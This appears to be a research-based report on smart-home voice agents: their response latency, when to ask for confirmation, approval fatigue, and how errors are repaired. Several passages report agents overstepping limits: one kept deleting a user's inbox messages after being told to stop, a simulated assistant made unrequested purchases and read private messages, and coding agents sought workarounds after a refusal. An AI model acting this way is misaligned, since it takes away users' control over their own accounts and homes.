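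The time per call also varies. *LLM-based Question-Answer Framework for Sensor-driven HVAC System Interaction* (2025) describes a heating and cooling assistant whose planning model took longer than any other component, and longer still when the request was ambiguous or the plan needed more text. A model that writes out its reasoning before each tool call therefore adds delay to every call.

### What the extra time bought in SimuHome

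Seo and colleagues measured how long three models took to complete tasks in SimuHome. These are the mean times and success rates for feasible requests:

| Model | Direct command: time | Direct command: success | Implied wish: time | Implied wish: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22.9 s | 84% | 23.6 s | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.1 s | 76% | 57.5 s | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.6 s | 86% | 109.4 s | 80% |

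Unlike GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 reasoned at length before acting. On direct commands, GPT-5.1 took more than three times as long as GPT-4.1 and succeeded in one more episode out of 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro took nearly three times as long as GPT-4.1 and succeeded in four fewer episodes.

Reasoning was more useful when the person only implied what they wanted. GPT-5.1 had a much higher success rate than GPT-4.1 on these requests, though some of the gap came from the simulator checking GPT-4.1's lights before they had finished fading. Reasoning improved accuracy most, relative to the delay it added, on requests that contained a contradiction about the time. GPT-5.1 caught all of them in an average of 13.5 seconds, while GPT-4.1 handled 12% correctly in 12.3 seconds.

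These times come from benchmark runs of 2025 models, not from products. Each episode required several lookups and was timed until the agent finished, so a lamp may have changed before the timing ended. Seo and colleagues still considered GPT-4.1 slow for live use. Their results suggest saving long reasoning for requests that need it, because an extra minute of reasoning barely helps with simple commands.

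### Handling simple commands without the model

An agent can respond faster by skipping the language model for simple commands. In Home Assistant, the command-matching agent Assist handles requests first by default, and only those it can't match go to the language model. Assist can handle "Turn on the kitchen light" itself, but "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" goes to the model. In the illustrative budget, skipping the model would cut the total from 1.8 seconds to about one second.

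The main drawback is that replies become inconsistent. Home Assistant's *Create a personality with AI* explains that when Assist handles a command, the reply is fast but lacks the personality the user chose for the model. It recommends the setting to people who "would rather your lights are turned on faster". Someone who wants every reply to sound like Santa Claus has to turn the setting off and accept slower replies.

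Home Assistant can also send a request to the language model when Assist could have handled it faster on its own. In May 2026, a user described this problem on Home Assistant's forum in *Conversation agent ignoring "Prefer handling locally"*. Assist could answer "What is the attic temperature?" instantly on its own. With a language model attached, the same question went to the model, which took 30 seconds and gave a wrong answer. Tobias had reported a similar problem in March in *Voice Pipeline, command isn't processed locally*. Someone replying in that thread suggested that Assist may handle only the first message in a conversation, and that the conversation resets after five minutes of inactivity.

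These are individual reports, but the fault they describe would be very confusing at home, because the same command would be quick on its own but slow in the middle of a chat. Builders should test simple commands both alone and after other requests, and the software should record which system handled each command.

### Smaller and local models

A small model can run on a computer in the home, which keeps recordings and device data private and avoids sending requests to a company's servers. *Harmony* (Yin, Zhang and Kawahara, 2024) showed that such a model could make good decisions. Its assistant used Llama3-8B, a small open model, in separate stages to interpret each request, decide what to do and write the commands. It scored 92% on an automatic test of whether its plans were feasible, compared with 90% for Sasha with GPT-4 and 63% for Sasha with Llama3-8B. Eighteen people also rated its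 actions more highly than those of either version of Sasha. But the paper gives no response times, so it doesn't show whether a local assistant is fast.

In *AdaHome*, Lim, Li and Stein (2026) measured speed on an ordinary computer costing about £200–300. They rebuilt Harmony with a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. This version took 28.8 seconds on average to handle a direct command and got 41% right, often because its reasoning led it to turn on extra devices. Their own system, AdaHome, first classifies each command and skips the reasoning for direct ones. It got 87% right but still took 10.5 seconds, which is far too slow for a light.

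Better hardware makes a large difference to response time. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested language models that give instructions to a humanoid robot. A local model on a powerful graphics card typically took 1.3 seconds per command, while three cloud models took between 4.4 and 5.9 seconds under the same conditions. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025), cloud-based home assistants averaged about five seconds. The paper's local assistant was slightly slower, but its response times varied less.

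*Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) got much faster results by having the model score options from lists without writing any text. For "dim the living room light to 40%", the model scores a list of rooms, then the devices in the chosen room, then the operations of the chosen device. Ordinary software reads the number 40 from the request. Trail refuses to act if the combined confidence in the three choices is too low.

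The researchers compared Trail with other local systems, first on homes and phrasing like those in the training data and then with changes to the homes or the wording:

| System | Typical model time | Correct, familiar | Correct, changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail | 0.17 s | 86.2% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained to write commands | 0.5–0.6 s | 89.7% | 69.8% |
| VCU-LLM | 0.08–0.09 s | 84.9% | 50.5% |

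VCU-LLM, which combines a very small model with stored examples, was the fastest but coped badly with change. It was less than a tenth of a second faster than Trail, which would be hard to notice, so Trail is clearly the better choice. Trail made about five decisions per request but was still faster than a model that wrote a single answer, because each decision was so short. With 0.17 seconds of model time, the illustrative total falls to about 1.2 seconds.

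Trail's response times exclude the time taken by speech and devices, and they were measured on a professional graphics card that few homes have. Trail also handled only 70% of requests correctly when people stated a goal without naming an action, and 69% in a set of entirely new homes. A sensible product might use something like Trail for plain commands and send the requests it refuses to a larger model.

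Readers should also treat researchers' tests of rival systems with some caution. When Masood and colleagues rebuilt AdaHome and ran it on their own, stricter test, it scored only 31% on familiar homes. Builders should test any system they are considering on the hardware and commands they expect to support.

### Fewer calls and less repeated text

An agent can make fewer calls if the platform includes the relevant device states, which it already has, with the request. The model may then be able to write the right command straight away. Describing every device in a large home saves less time because the model has more to read. It may also reduce accuracy on ambiguous requests, since most models in *SMH-Bench* did better when they could look things up step by step. Supplying the state of the room where the person is speaking is a reasonable compromise.

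Reusing stored commands, as IoTGPT does, also saves calls, but the agent would repeat a stored mistake just as quickly. In one test, Yu and colleagues asked IoTGPT to save energy if nobody was home, and it added an unwanted door lock command to the correct commands for turning off appliances. Someone should check commands like these before the agent reuses them.

Prompt caching saves time within each call. The model's provider stores the processed form of text that stays the same, such as the instructions and the list of tools, so the model doesn't have to process it again. Home Assistant's *Anthropic*, a guide to connecting Claude models, says caching reduces delay and cost when the model makes a tool call or the person replies. The cache lasts five minutes. Storing text in it costs 25% more than ordinary input, so caching can make a single question with no follow-up more expensive.

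Caching can greatly reduce response times in long sessions. In the robot study, an early run with a Claude model and no caching had a median of 48.3 seconds per command, and the time rose from 17.6 to 85.0 seconds as the session grew. With caching, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a median of 4.9 seconds. Device readings change, so they shouldn't be in the cached part. The software can put the fixed instructions first and add fresh readings at the end.

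### Acknowledging a request early

When an agent can't act quickly, it can still show that it heard the request. In the virtual reality experiment, thinking gestures and phrases made the characters seem quicker at delays of 4.0 and 6.5 seconds, but didn't significantly improve ratings of competence or willingness to talk again. The loading icon and sound had no significant effect on any rating. A smart speaker can't gesture, and hearing "Hmm, let's see..." before every routine command would become tiresome, so the phrase makes more sense for an unusually slow request.

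Streaming speech also lets an assistant start answering sooner, though it doesn't speed up actions such as turning on a light. Home Assistant's system can start speaking once the model has written a few words. With the prompt "Tell me a long story about a frog", this cut the wait for speech from 6.62 to 0.51 seconds with its cloud voice and from 5.31 to 0.56 seconds with its local one.

An early acknowledgement can falsely report success. The agent can say "Locking the front door" as soon as it has understood the request, but it has to wait for the second reading of the lock's state before saying "locked". If it uses tones, the one for "heard you" should differ from the one for "done". A lamp in the same room needs neither, since the person can see it change. Asking for permission before an action adds at least one more exchange to the wait, so none of these methods will make such an action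 feel instant.

### Google's speed problems in 2026

Google spent much of 2026 trying to make Gemini for Home faster. In its May notes, Google said it had optimised how it processed device commands, making actions such as turning on lights "noticeably faster".

Schenck (2026) reported in *Google Home devices not listening to you today?* that on 30 June, Google Home devices across the United States and Canada began taking up to a minute to respond or not responding at all. Google acknowledged "increased latency or timing out" and promised a fix, Schenck (2026) reported in *There's a fix on the way for Google Home devices*. On 2 July, Davies (2026), in *‘I really hope Google puts more effort into things’*, described similar complaints from buyers of Google's new speaker. The timing suggests a shared cause, but Google's statement didn't give one. The language model may not have been involved,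 since a fault in any shared online service could slow every speaker at once.

The October improvement to local control shortens only the device time in the budget. If it halved the illustrative device time of 0.3 seconds, a 1.8-second command would still take 1.65 seconds. Google reported a larger gain from local control in November 2025, with Matter lights, plugs and switches responding up to twice as fast in its Android app. A tap in an app needs no speech recognition or language model, so device time makes up much more of the wait.

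Keverenge (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* that faster handling of common voice commands had reached all early access users by 25 November, and that some people had already warmed to Gemini after its responses became quicker. This is decent evidence that the change was noticeable, but it doesn't show how many seconds Google saved.

The summer slowdown is also a reason to look beyond typical response times. In the robot study, GPT-4o-mini had a median response time of 4.4 seconds, compared with 5.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its slowest 5% of responses took 13 seconds or more, compared with 8.5 for Gemini. Someone who gives GPT-4o-mini 20 commands a day would wait 13 seconds or more about once a day. Evaluators should report the slowest responses as well as the median. They should also record when the speech ends, when each model call starts and finishes,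 and when the device changes, so they can tell whether a slow light needs a faster model, fewer calls or a better connection.

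## When to ask for confirmation

If an agent asks "Unlock the back door?" before acting, the request takes several seconds longer, but the person can stop a mistake before it happens. Confirmation is worth the delay only if a mistake would be serious and the person is likely to notice it.

### Six ways to check

| Form | Example | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back while acting | "Turning off the bedroom lamp" | A wrong device or value | The action has already begun |
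| Yes/no question | "Unlock the back door?" | A wrong device or value, before anything happens | Anyone can say yes |
| PIN | "What's your PIN?" | A speaker who isn't allowed to do this | It may not reveal which action the agent chose |
| Approval on a phone | A message with "Allow" and "Deny" | A wrong action or an unauthorised speaker | The phone may be in another room |
| Button on the device | Pressing "Start" on the oven | A wrong device, or a command from outside the room | It is no use to someone away from home |
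| Delay with a chance to cancel | "Starting the oven in ten seconds" | A mistake that someone hears and stops in time | The action goes ahead if nobody is listening |

In a read-back, the agent says what it is doing without waiting for approval, so it isn't strictly a confirmation. This works well for a lamp, where a mistake is easy to undo, but a user who wanted tea would hear "Brewing a coffee" only after the machine had started.

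If an agent asks "Start the oven?", the oven stays off unless someone says yes, whereas after a ten-second warning it starts unless someone objects. A warning followed by a delay therefore suits actions that are safer to carry out than to skip, such as locking the front door at night.

An agent can use a yes/no question to check what a person wants and a PIN to check who is speaking. Amazon's *Add PIN Confirmation to Alexa Skills* shows these as separate steps in a sample conversation about ordering a taxi. Alexa gives the price and journey time, asks whether to book, and requests the PIN only after the person says yes.

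### Google's and Amazon's rules

Google's *Secondary User Verification* sets out when device makers must add a check to voice commands for Google Assistant. Google requires a PIN for unlocking a lock, disarming an alarm, and turning a camera on or off. It also requires one for opening and closing connected doors, garages, gates and windows, and for restarting or updating a router. Device makers can add a yes/no question to anything else, but Google advises against relying on one for security devices.

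The confirmation check takes place partly outside the assistant. When someone asks to unlock a door, the assistant sends the command to the lock maker's software, which returns an error code indicating that a PIN is required. The assistant asks for the PIN and resends the command with it. The lock maker's software then checks the PIN and unlocks the door if it is correct. After too many wrong attempts, the assistant can direct the person to the device's app. The lock maker can also skip the PIN when an electronic key fob is near the door.

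This design suits language model agents because the lock stays shut even if the model fails to ask. An instruction in the model's prompt gives much weaker protection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent started deleting messages from her inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. Google's yes/no check is also weaker than its PIN, because the repeated command contains only a marker that the person agreed. Ordinary software should set that marker from the person's reply, so that the model can't set it itself.

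The wording of the question matters too. In one of Google's examples, someone sets an air conditioner to heat, and the assistant asks whether they are sure they want it at 28 degrees. The person never mentioned a temperature, so the question shows them a value they might want to change. Google's lock example is less helpful because the assistant responds to "Unlock the door" by asking only for the security code. In a house with two smart locks, someone could give the correct code and unlock a door they didn't mean to.

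Amazon also treats unlocking as riskier than locking. Its instructions for lock makers, updated in September 2026, state that voice unlocking is off until the owner enables it in the Alexa app, and they mention no such step for locking. When the feature launched, Consumer Reports wrote that owners had to re-enter their Amazon password, set up a PIN and say it every time they unlocked the door. According to the lock maker Schlage (2023), three wrong PINs disable voice unlocking until the owner turns it back on in the app. Amazon also requires customers to switch on voice disarming for security systems and to use a PIN or a separate voice code (*Alexa, Arm My Security System*, 2018).

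Schlage also notes that Alexa routines can include unlocking. If a routine unlocks the door at 8 a.m., there may be nobody in the room to give a PIN. The household decides to allow the unlocking when someone creates the routine, so the agent should ask for approval then and say explicitly that the routine will unlock the door.

### Working out when a question is worth it

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gave a general method for deciding when software should act, ask or do nothing. Its example was LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut weighed the benefit of being right against the harm of being wrong for each option, which produced two probability thresholds. It did nothing below the lower threshold, asked the user between the two, and opened the calendar above the upper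 one. Users could set the thresholds themselves.

A home agent responding to a command mostly has to choose between acting and asking. As with a clarifying question, it should weigh the expected harm of a mistake against the inconvenience of asking, but a confirmation helps only if the person notices the mistake. Four quantities therefore matter:

- *p* is the chance that the chosen action is wrong.
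- *C* is the cost if it is wrong.
- *r* is the chance that the person catches the mistake when asked.
- *a* is the cost of asking.

If the agent acts at once, its expected loss is *p* × *C*. If it asks, the person spends *a* on the question and some mistakes still get through, so the expected loss is *a* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *C*. Asking is better when the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to:

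*p* × *C* × *r* > *a*

Suppose the agent is wrong 5% of the time, people catch 90% of its mistakes when asked to confirm, and each question takes four seconds of their time. Turning off the wrong lamp wastes ten seconds. The household considers a wrongly unlocked door as bad as losing 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours.

| | Wrong lamp | Wrongly unlocked door |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from acting at once | 0.5 s | 500 s |
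| Loss that a question prevents | 0.45 s | 450 s |
| Cost of asking | 4 s | 4 s |
| Better choice | Act | Ask |

Neither result is close. With these numbers, the agent should ask about the lamp only if its chance of being wrong exceeds 44%, and about the door if that chance exceeds 0.04%. The 10,000 seconds is a guess, but the agent should ask about the door even at a tenth of that value.

The rule ignores that people may reject a correct action and that fixing a mistake they catch takes time. It also treats each question separately, although asking too many can make people pay less attention to later ones.

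### When people approve by habit

If people get used to saying yes, they may catch only 10% of mistakes. Asking would then reduce the door's expected loss from 500 seconds to 450, compared with 50 when they catch 90%. By the rule, the agent should still ask, because the question takes four seconds and prevents 50 seconds of expected loss, but asking would not be enough to make unlocking the door safe.

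The best measurements of how people respond to confirmation requests come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research company run sessions with 1,053 paid professional testers and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

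Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Computer commands are also harder to understand than "Unlock the back door?" The drop over a session is still good evidence that people pay less attention as they get more requests, an effect that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

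Yan's experiment is closer to household use. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these. They also blocked about 6% of the actions the task required.

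Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Thirty of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many would welcome. Only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. So 60% is a rough estimate of how often these participants caught unwanted actions, and it may be too low.

Putting these results into the rule, with the same 5% chance of error and four-second question, shows how much depends on attention:

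| Chance that the person catches the mistake | Door loss that remains, out of 500 s | Smallest mistake worth asking about |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, assumed | 50 s | 89 s |
| 60%, Yan's participants | 200 s | 133 s |
| 14%, Anthropic's testers | 430 s | 571 s |
| 10%, assumed | 450 s | 800 s |

Four seconds per approval may also be too short. Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on 18 approvals, or about eight seconds each. Using eight seconds instead would double every figure in the last column.

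Letting people set standing rules may not solve the problem. Another group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unwanted actions that the assistant asked them about. They answered an average of 10.9 questions, compared with 18 for people who had to approve every action, but setting the rules took time, and the total time saved was too small to be reliable. Yan recruited extra people for this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison between groups is weaker than the finding that people mostly chose "ask".

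Builders should therefore be wary of offering "ask every time" as the safe default for everything, and they should not treat repeated approval as permission to stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, without trusting the agent any more than before.

### Questions that people can answer

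People can't catch a mistake if the request for approval doesn't make clear what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the agent had asked for approval without making the effect clear. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the user can't tell from it what the file will do.

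"Run the evening routine?" has the same fault if the routine also turns off the outdoor camera. A better question is "This will also turn off the outdoor camera. Go ahead?" *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests for permission should show whether the person can recover from the action. In a home, the agent could add "I can't stop the wash once it starts."

People seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests. Plans also give people more to disagree with, so attention doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, if a user's request involves ten devices, a short summary of the plan is probably better than ten questions.

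The agent must also respect a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that coding agents look for another way to reach their goal when someone denies permission. At home, a person who refuses to let the agent unlock the front door probably doesn't want it to open the garage instead. Software should end the task after a refusal unless the person suggests an alternative.

### How often to check during a long task

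Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied agent tasks with many steps. They first watched eight people supervise agents that planned trips, filled shopping carts and edited images. When the final result was wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, looked for the first bad step, explained the correction and waited while the agent redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said of having to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

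The researchers then built a model to choose the checkpoints. It weighs the time people need to check and diagnose a result against the time the agent would need to redo its work, taking into account the chance of an error at each step. In an experiment with 48 people and simulated tasks of eight to 16 steps, they compared these checkpoints with a single check at the end of the task.

The average task took 229 seconds with the checkpoints and 265 seconds without them, or 13.5% less time. The checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and only about 2% when it came in the middle, and they made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the checkpoints.

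Early checks help in the model because one bad step spoils those that follow. But many home requests have steps that don't depend on each other. If an agent preparing a house for guests picks the wrong lamp, the music and heating can still be right. An agent should pause for confirmation where later actions depend on earlier ones, for example after choosing the dates for a week of holiday heating but before writing each day's schedule.

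### Where the error estimate comes from

Applying the decision rule requires an estimate of the chance that an action is wrong. Published test results can be a starting point, such as the strongest models' 6% error rate on plain commands in *SMH-Bench*. But that figure is an average over many simulated homes, and the rate may be higher in a particular house where, for example, two lamps have similar names.

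Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with the failure rate measured in testing and updating it from experience. Suppose the builder treats the 5% starting estimate as one failure in 20 attempts. After 50 more commands without a failure, the estimate falls to one in 70, or 1.4%. If the next 20 commands instead include two failures, it rises to three in 40, or 7.5%. The software can keep separate counts for different kinds of command, since an agent that is good at controlling lamps may be poor at setting schedules.

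This works for common actions where a mistake does little harm. For the door, the agent would need about 2,230 correct unlockings in a row, or three years at two a day, before the estimate fell below the 0.04% threshold. The counts should also come from device readings and corrections, because a person who says yes by habit provides no evidence that the action was right.

### Can the model say how sure it is?

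A builder could also ask the model for its own estimate. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. After each attempt, a second copy of the model reviewed the work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
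| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were too high and were poor at separating successful attempts from failed ones. Given a random successful attempt and a random failed one, the model would give the successful one the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Asking the reviewer to look for faults reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, and for Gemini and Claude it seemed to slightly improve the separation between successful and failed attempts. Software can also correct the estimates by comparing past estimates with past results. For GPT, this made the average estimate almost exactly right, but it couldn't identify which attempts had failed. If an agent gives every action a 95% chance of success, its estimates can be right on average without helping it decide when to ask for confirmation.

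Home commands are far easier than these programming tasks, and newer models may judge themselves better, but similar problems appear in simpler settings. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had five models give separate scores for their confidence in the action and their uncertainty about the request. In a text-based household game where half the requests lacked important details, this raised a combined measure of catching unclear requests and avoiding needless questions by 73% on average, compared with using a single confidence score. The models' stated confidence still exceeded their actual success, so it was more useful for ranking actions than as a probability.

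Separating the two numbers is useful because an agent that is uncertain about the request should ask a clarifying question, while one with low confidence in the action has reason to ask for confirmation or check the device again.

Training may improve the estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small models when their stated confidence matched the result. The models learned to predict earlier which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. A home agent trained this way might predict that it is likely to fail at setting heating schedules, but not detect an error in today's schedule.

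The source of the agent's information can also affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools that return unreliable evidence, such as web search, make agents overconfident. An outdated record of a home's devices could plausibly have the same effect.

The decision often doesn't require a precise estimate of the chance of error. If that chance is between 1% and 20%, and people catch 90% of mistakes, the agent should act without asking when a mistake would lose the user less than 22 seconds, and ask when it would lose them more than about seven minutes. The model's confidence matters only between those limits, for actions such as starting a robot vacuum during a phone call. For these actions, a builder can have the agent ask an extra question when confidence is low, but high confidence should never remove the confirmation step for a lock.

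### Who is answering?

A microphone picks up everyone in range, including people outside. One participant in *Lock Production Capabilities*, a discussion on Samsung's SmartThings forum, said the PIN was meant to keep someone outside from unlocking the door by shouting a command. A yes/no question would not prevent this, because the same person could shout "yes".

Voice recognition alone isn't enough for Amazon's strictest identity checks. Amazon gives each identification a confidence level, and a speaker reaches level 400 only by passing both voice recognition and a PIN check. Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* requires either this level or a PIN managed by the car maker before Alexa unlocks a car remotely.

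Anyone in the room can hear a spoken PIN, and Schlage recommends changing it regularly. A child who hears a parent say the PIN every afternoon can repeat it, and software that checks only the digits will accept it. Approval on a parent's locked phone is safer for such a household. It is also safer for an oven, because a five-year-old can say "yes" as easily as an adult.

Guests have the opposite problem, because they may be allowed to do something but unable to prove it. Under Amazon's rules for cars, a new household member without a stored voice profile can't unlock the car by voice, and Alexa should tell them to set one up. That is reasonable for a car, but a weekend guest shouldn't need to record their voice to open a garage. The household needs another method, such as a wall button or a temporary keypad code.

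The person may not hear the question because they have left the room or are on the phone. LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want its help, then apologised and disappeared. A home agent can also stop waiting after a few seconds, but it should then leave the action undone and say so. If the action matters, the agent can send the question to the person's phone.

Confirmation questions and approvals should expire quickly. If the agent asks "Start the oven?" and a person says "yes" to someone else half a minute later, the oven shouldn't start. Each approval should also apply only to the device and value in the question, so if the temperature changes from 180 to 220 degrees, the agent should ask again. A plain "yes" from the microphone is weak evidence that anyone agreed, because an assistant can mistake its own voice for a request, as Gemini Live did.

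### The case for asking less

People use voice control because it is quick, and many would use the switch instead if they had to confirm every lamp command. Someone who gives 30 lamp commands a day would spend two minutes confirming them. With the figures in the example, confirming them would save only 13.5 seconds otherwise lost to mistakes.

Frequent questions may do more harm later, if people stop paying attention to them. If 30 questions about lamps reduce a person's chance of catching a wrongly unlocked door from 90% to 10%, the expected loss at each unlocking rises by 400 seconds. No experiment has measured that effect in a home, and people may still pay attention to an unusual question about a door. But the possibility is a good reason to ask rarely, and to make questions about locks sound different from ordinary replies.

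Many people avoid frequent confirmation requests when they can. In Claude Code, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about computer commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. If a household can't turn off confirmation requests for its lamps alone, it may turn them off for every device.

Builders can reduce the number of questions an agent asks without removing protection. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that confining its coding agent to a restricted environment cut permission requests by 84%. In a home, ordinary software could set a similar limit, such as letting the agent change the heating freely between 17 and 22 degrees and having it ask only outside that range. When a mistake is reversible, an easy way to undo it can replace a question.

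An automatic check can also compare the tool call with the person's words. If someone said "front door" and the call would unlock the back door, the software can stop it without asking anyone. The check can't detect whether the speaker is a burglar or misspoke, so it doesn't replace the PIN.

Evaluators can easily adapt Anthropic's swapped-command test. In a simulated home, they can have the agent occasionally propose the wrong door and record how many people notice, at the start and after a week of normal use. They should also count the correct actions people reject and the questions they leave unanswered. If people rarely notice the wrong door, the builder should change the question or require a stronger check, because asking the same question more often is likely to make people even less attentive.

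## Repairing and undoing mistakes

Confirmation questions don't prevent every mistake, and an agent that sensibly changes lamps without asking will sometimes change the wrong one. The person then has to make the agent understand the correction, and the agent may have to undo what it changed.

### What people do when a command fails

Someone whose command fails can repeat it, reword it, shorten it, use the switch or give up. Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) recorded these choices in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*. They put Amazon Echo speakers in 15 older adults' homes for four weeks, with recorders that captured each exchange with Alexa and the ten seconds after it. The participants used the older Alexa, mostly for questions, music, radio and reminders.

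About a quarter of the 2,552 exchanges (632) went wrong. People noticed roughly 80% of these errors and most often responded by repeating themselves. Many of the errors were failed attempts to fix an earlier one, so the researchers also grouped them into 346 separate problems. People solved 46% of the problems and did not retry 108 of them. The first retry worked in 107 of 238 cases (45%), the second in 26 of 88 (30%) and the third in 15 of 44 (34%). After one failed retry, someone trying to control a light would do better to use the switch.

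Over four weeks of practice, the error rate stayed between 20% and 30%, and people got no better at fixing errors. Many had trouble stopping a ringing reminder because they answered it as they would a person, with "Thank you" or "I got it". One woman told Alexa twice that she had taken her medicine and then said "Cancel medicine". The reminder kept ringing until she said "Cancel the alert".

Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really bad PA*, interviewed 14 regular users of assistants on phones and tablets, most of whom used Siri. These users had learned to use only keywords, choose more specific terms and pronounce them carefully. Most made up their minds about the assistant after it had failed two to six times at an important task. One woman said she gave it the benefit of the doubt and then thought, "no, you're always going to be rubbish". People went back to the touchscreen or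 kept the assistant for simple jobs such as reminders.

Participants who didn't consider themselves technical were more likely to blame themselves for failures. In a smart home, someone who thinks they used the wrong words may waste a lot of effort rewording a command when the real fault is an expired connection to the lamp maker's account.

People often guess when they reword a failed voice command. *Patterns for How Users Overcome Obstacles in Voice User Interfaces* (Myers, Furqan and colleagues, 2018) studied 12 people who used a voice-controlled calendar over three sessions. Language-processing errors were the most common obstacle, though other obstacles were more likely to frustrate or confuse people. Participants tended to guess at a command instead of using the visual aids or recalling what had worked before. *Try, Try, Try Again* (Myers, Laris Pardo and colleagues, 2021), a larger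 study with 50 people, found that they usually changed the details of a command before they changed its keyword. For example, if "Plan an event" failed, a person might try "Plan an event tomorrow at 3 PM", even though the problem could be the word "plan".

Abandoning a failed request seems to reduce users' satisfaction more than having to repair it. In *Alexa, You're Really Stupid*, Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues (2022) studied nine families who used Alexa for five weeks. Families who abandoned more failed requests were less satisfied, while the number they repaired had no measurable effect, though with so few families a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. In *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) found that people often stop using an assistant for a task that failed, but resume after a short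 time. Undemanding tasks such as playing music help rebuild their trust.

### Old habits with new assistants

Language models can repair some misunderstandings that the older assistants could not. In *User Interaction Patterns and Breakdowns in Conversing with LLM-Powered Voice Assistants* (Mahmood, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 people talked to a ChatGPT-powered assistant to describe medical symptoms, plan a trip and argue with it about its opinions. The model compensated for most of the errors in recognising what people meant, and it started repairs itself when it detected a problem.

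In the home study, the older Alexa started a repair in fewer than 5% of errors. Its attempts succeeded more often than people's, but this may be partly because it tended to step in when someone hadn't finished a sentence, an error that is easy to fix.

None of the tasks in the ChatGPT study involved a device, so the results don't show how well this works when a wrong guess takes effect at once.

Researchers know little about how people correct the new assistants. *Feedback by Design* (2026) notes that the field has paid relatively little attention to how people word their criticisms or when they abandon a repair. The way the two designs work still gives some idea of which habits are worth keeping:

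| Habit | With a template matcher | With a language model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same words | Helps mainly if the assistant misheard | Can help because the model's output varies, but may apply "a bit brighter" twice |
| Cutting the request down to keywords | Often helps | Can remove details the model needs |
| Using a device's exact name | Helps | Still helps |
| Saying what was wrong | Usually fails | Should work while the agent still has the earlier request |
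| Starting again | Clears the failed command | May leave the earlier misunderstanding in the model's context |

The biggest change is that people can now correct one detail of a command. With older assistants, they generally had to cancel the command and repeat all of it, as *ScratchThat* (Wu, 2019) explains. Wu's system let someone order a pizza from Pizza Hut and then say "actually make that Papa John's". Language models can handle this kind of correction without a special system.

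A correction is harder to handle after the agent has acted. Suppose the agent turns on the desk lamp and the person says, "No, the floor lamp." The agent should turn on the floor lamp and turn the desk lamp back off. If it treats the correction as a new command, both lamps will be on.

"No" is useful evidence that something has gone wrong. It was the most common spoken reaction to errors in the home study, but Alexa often labelled remarks made after an error as audio that wasn't meant for it. An agent that hears "no" just after acting should stop anything still in progress and reverse its last change if that is safe. It should then ask what the person wanted, unless they have already said. An agent can't take silence as approval, because people reacted aloud to only 14% of errors.

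### What an error message should contain

Misunderstandings are harder to repair when a device replies with a vague apology. Erin Beneteau and her colleagues gave Echo Dots to ten families for four weeks. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Alexa, Let's Work on Your Communication Skills*, she explains that replies such as "hmmm…I'm not sure" gave families no clue where the problem was. Families got more help when Alexa acted on its misunderstanding. For example, when a child said "count in Spanish", Alexa gave the Spanish word for "count", so the family could tell that it had heard the words correctly but misinterpreted them.

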